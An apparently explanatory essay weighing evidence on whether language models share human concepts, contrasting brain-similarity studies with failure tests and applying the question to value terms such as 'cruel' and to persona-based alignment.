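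Cirstea's appeal to dozens of studies also depends on how independent they are. Twelve independent matches, each with a ratio of 1.19, would have a combined ratio of about 7.9. Together with the failure, they would raise the probability to 0.61. But brain studies often share recordings, models and methods. At least two on Cirstea's list used the same passage-reading data with random splits, so a single flaw could affect both. If one confound produced all twelve matches, they should count for little more than one. Similarly, two failures such as a bad rhyme and a miscounted syllable shouldn't count twice if both result from the way models receive spelling, as they may.

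Nobody has measured probabilities like these for a real concept. Gröger and colleagues note that there is no scale of true values to compare similarity scores with. Researchers could estimate the first column by testing people, but to estimate the second they would need systems known to lack a concept.

### Failures count for more

People who give failures more weight can appeal to likelihood ratios. A result that almost every system would produce carries little information, but its absence can carry a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model makes human-like errors with probability 0.9 if it shares a human concept and 0.7 if it doesn't. Human-like errors then multiply the odds that it shares the concept by only about 1.3, but non-human errors divide them by three. So Max H can be right that human-like errors are weak evidence for human-like cognition, while non-human errors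 are still good evidence against it.

The idea of a severe test, from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, leads to the same conclusion. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) describes such a test as one that would probably refute a claim if the claim were wrong. An ordinary brain score is not a severe test, because very different models reach the same score. A good keystone question is a more severe test, because a system without the concept should often answer it incorrectly.

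But failures have this advantage only if a model with the concept would rarely fail. If interference made such a model fail 40% of the time instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio in the worked example would be 0.8, and the failure would be about as uninformative as the uncontrolled brain match. Failures therefore deserve more weight when people have taken the same test and researchers have ruled out the obvious kinds of interference. Few published failures meet both conditions.

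For alignment, this matters most with value terms such as "cruel". On this view, a representation of "cruel" that lies close to "brutal" and far from "kind" is not enough reason to trust a model to apply the word in an unfamiliar case. The model should first pass tests that a system with only a superficial grasp of cruelty would probably fail.

### Convergence counts for more

The opposite view gives more weight to similarity studies, because a single study may cover 1,854 kinds of object, while a failure concerns one concept in one task. People have gaps in their understanding too, and someone who misuses "disinterested" can still speak English. Several failures have also become less common. Newer models contradict themselves less often about single examples, and models that reason before answering do better on altered theory of mind stories.

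But improvement on known tests is a weak guide to unfamiliar cases. Developers may have trained their models on similar questions, and the remaining failures may be harder to find. The gain in self-consistency didn't extend to lists of examples. Likeness has also grown more slowly on several measures, and much of the likeness that remains concerns broad categories. Most cases that are hard to judge involve distinctions within one category, such as between two ways of keeping the same animal.

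If this view is right, we can reasonably rely on a model's understanding of "cruel" and treat odd answers as faults to repair. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) supports a similar approach in practice. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It recommends thinking about AI psychology in human terms. Such an Assistant would presumably depend on human ideas of how a helpful or kind character behaves.

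*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that training can fairly easily select a model for human-centred concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless". But it argues that relying on this method for systems far more capable than people is probably risky, because the persona theory doesn't fully explain how AI behaves even now. The disagreement is mostly about how far today's successes extend, which a similarity score for familiar words can't settle.

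### The weight depends on what sharing means

The two arguments may also mostly have different conclusions. Similarity studies give evidence about whether a model relates concepts as people do. Potemkins give evidence about whether it sorts examples correctly and uses a concept consistently, and metamers about which changes it ignores. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Multiplying the likelihood ratios, as in the worked example, then makes sense only after choosing one meaning of "sharing" and estimating every probability for that meaning.

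This answer fits the evidence best, but the two kinds of evidence should still be compared, because the senses are connected. A model that relates cruelty to suffering, helplessness and intent as people do is more likely to recognise a new case of cruelty than one that doesn't. Convergence is therefore some evidence about how a model sorts cases, though less direct than a sorting test.

Which sense matters depends on what someone wants from the model. A researcher who wants to find and monitor a model's representation of cruelty needs concepts arranged in a way that people can recognise, and can reasonably give convergence more weight. Someone who wants the model to judge whether a new way of treating animals is cruel needs it to sort cases as people would and to give the same verdict when the question is asked in another form, so they should give more weight to well-controlled failures.

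*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* also gives a specific reason for caution about value terms. In this study, 22 people listened to stories while a scanner recorded magnetic signals from their brains. The researchers tested how well ratings of the stories' words explained the link between the listeners' brain activity and the storyteller's. Ratings by people and by language models did about equally well overall, but the overall score hid differences in the structures behind them. These differences were largest for animacy, emotion and social content, all of which are involved in cruelty. Larger models only partly closed the gap. The newest of the five models was GPT-4.1, and the raters saw each word without its context, so current models may do better.

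Another difficulty with unfamiliar cases is that people may disagree about them. If they disagree about whether it is cruel to delete a simulated animal and restore it every day, there is no majority answer to check a model against, and no keystone. Researchers could instead take cases on which people agree and change one thing at a time, such as replacing a dog with an animal the model has seldom read about, or having the owner act from ignorance instead of malice. Suppose people's verdicts change with the owner's intent but not with the species. If the model's verdicts change with the species, it is not applying their concept of cruelty, even if it can define the word well.
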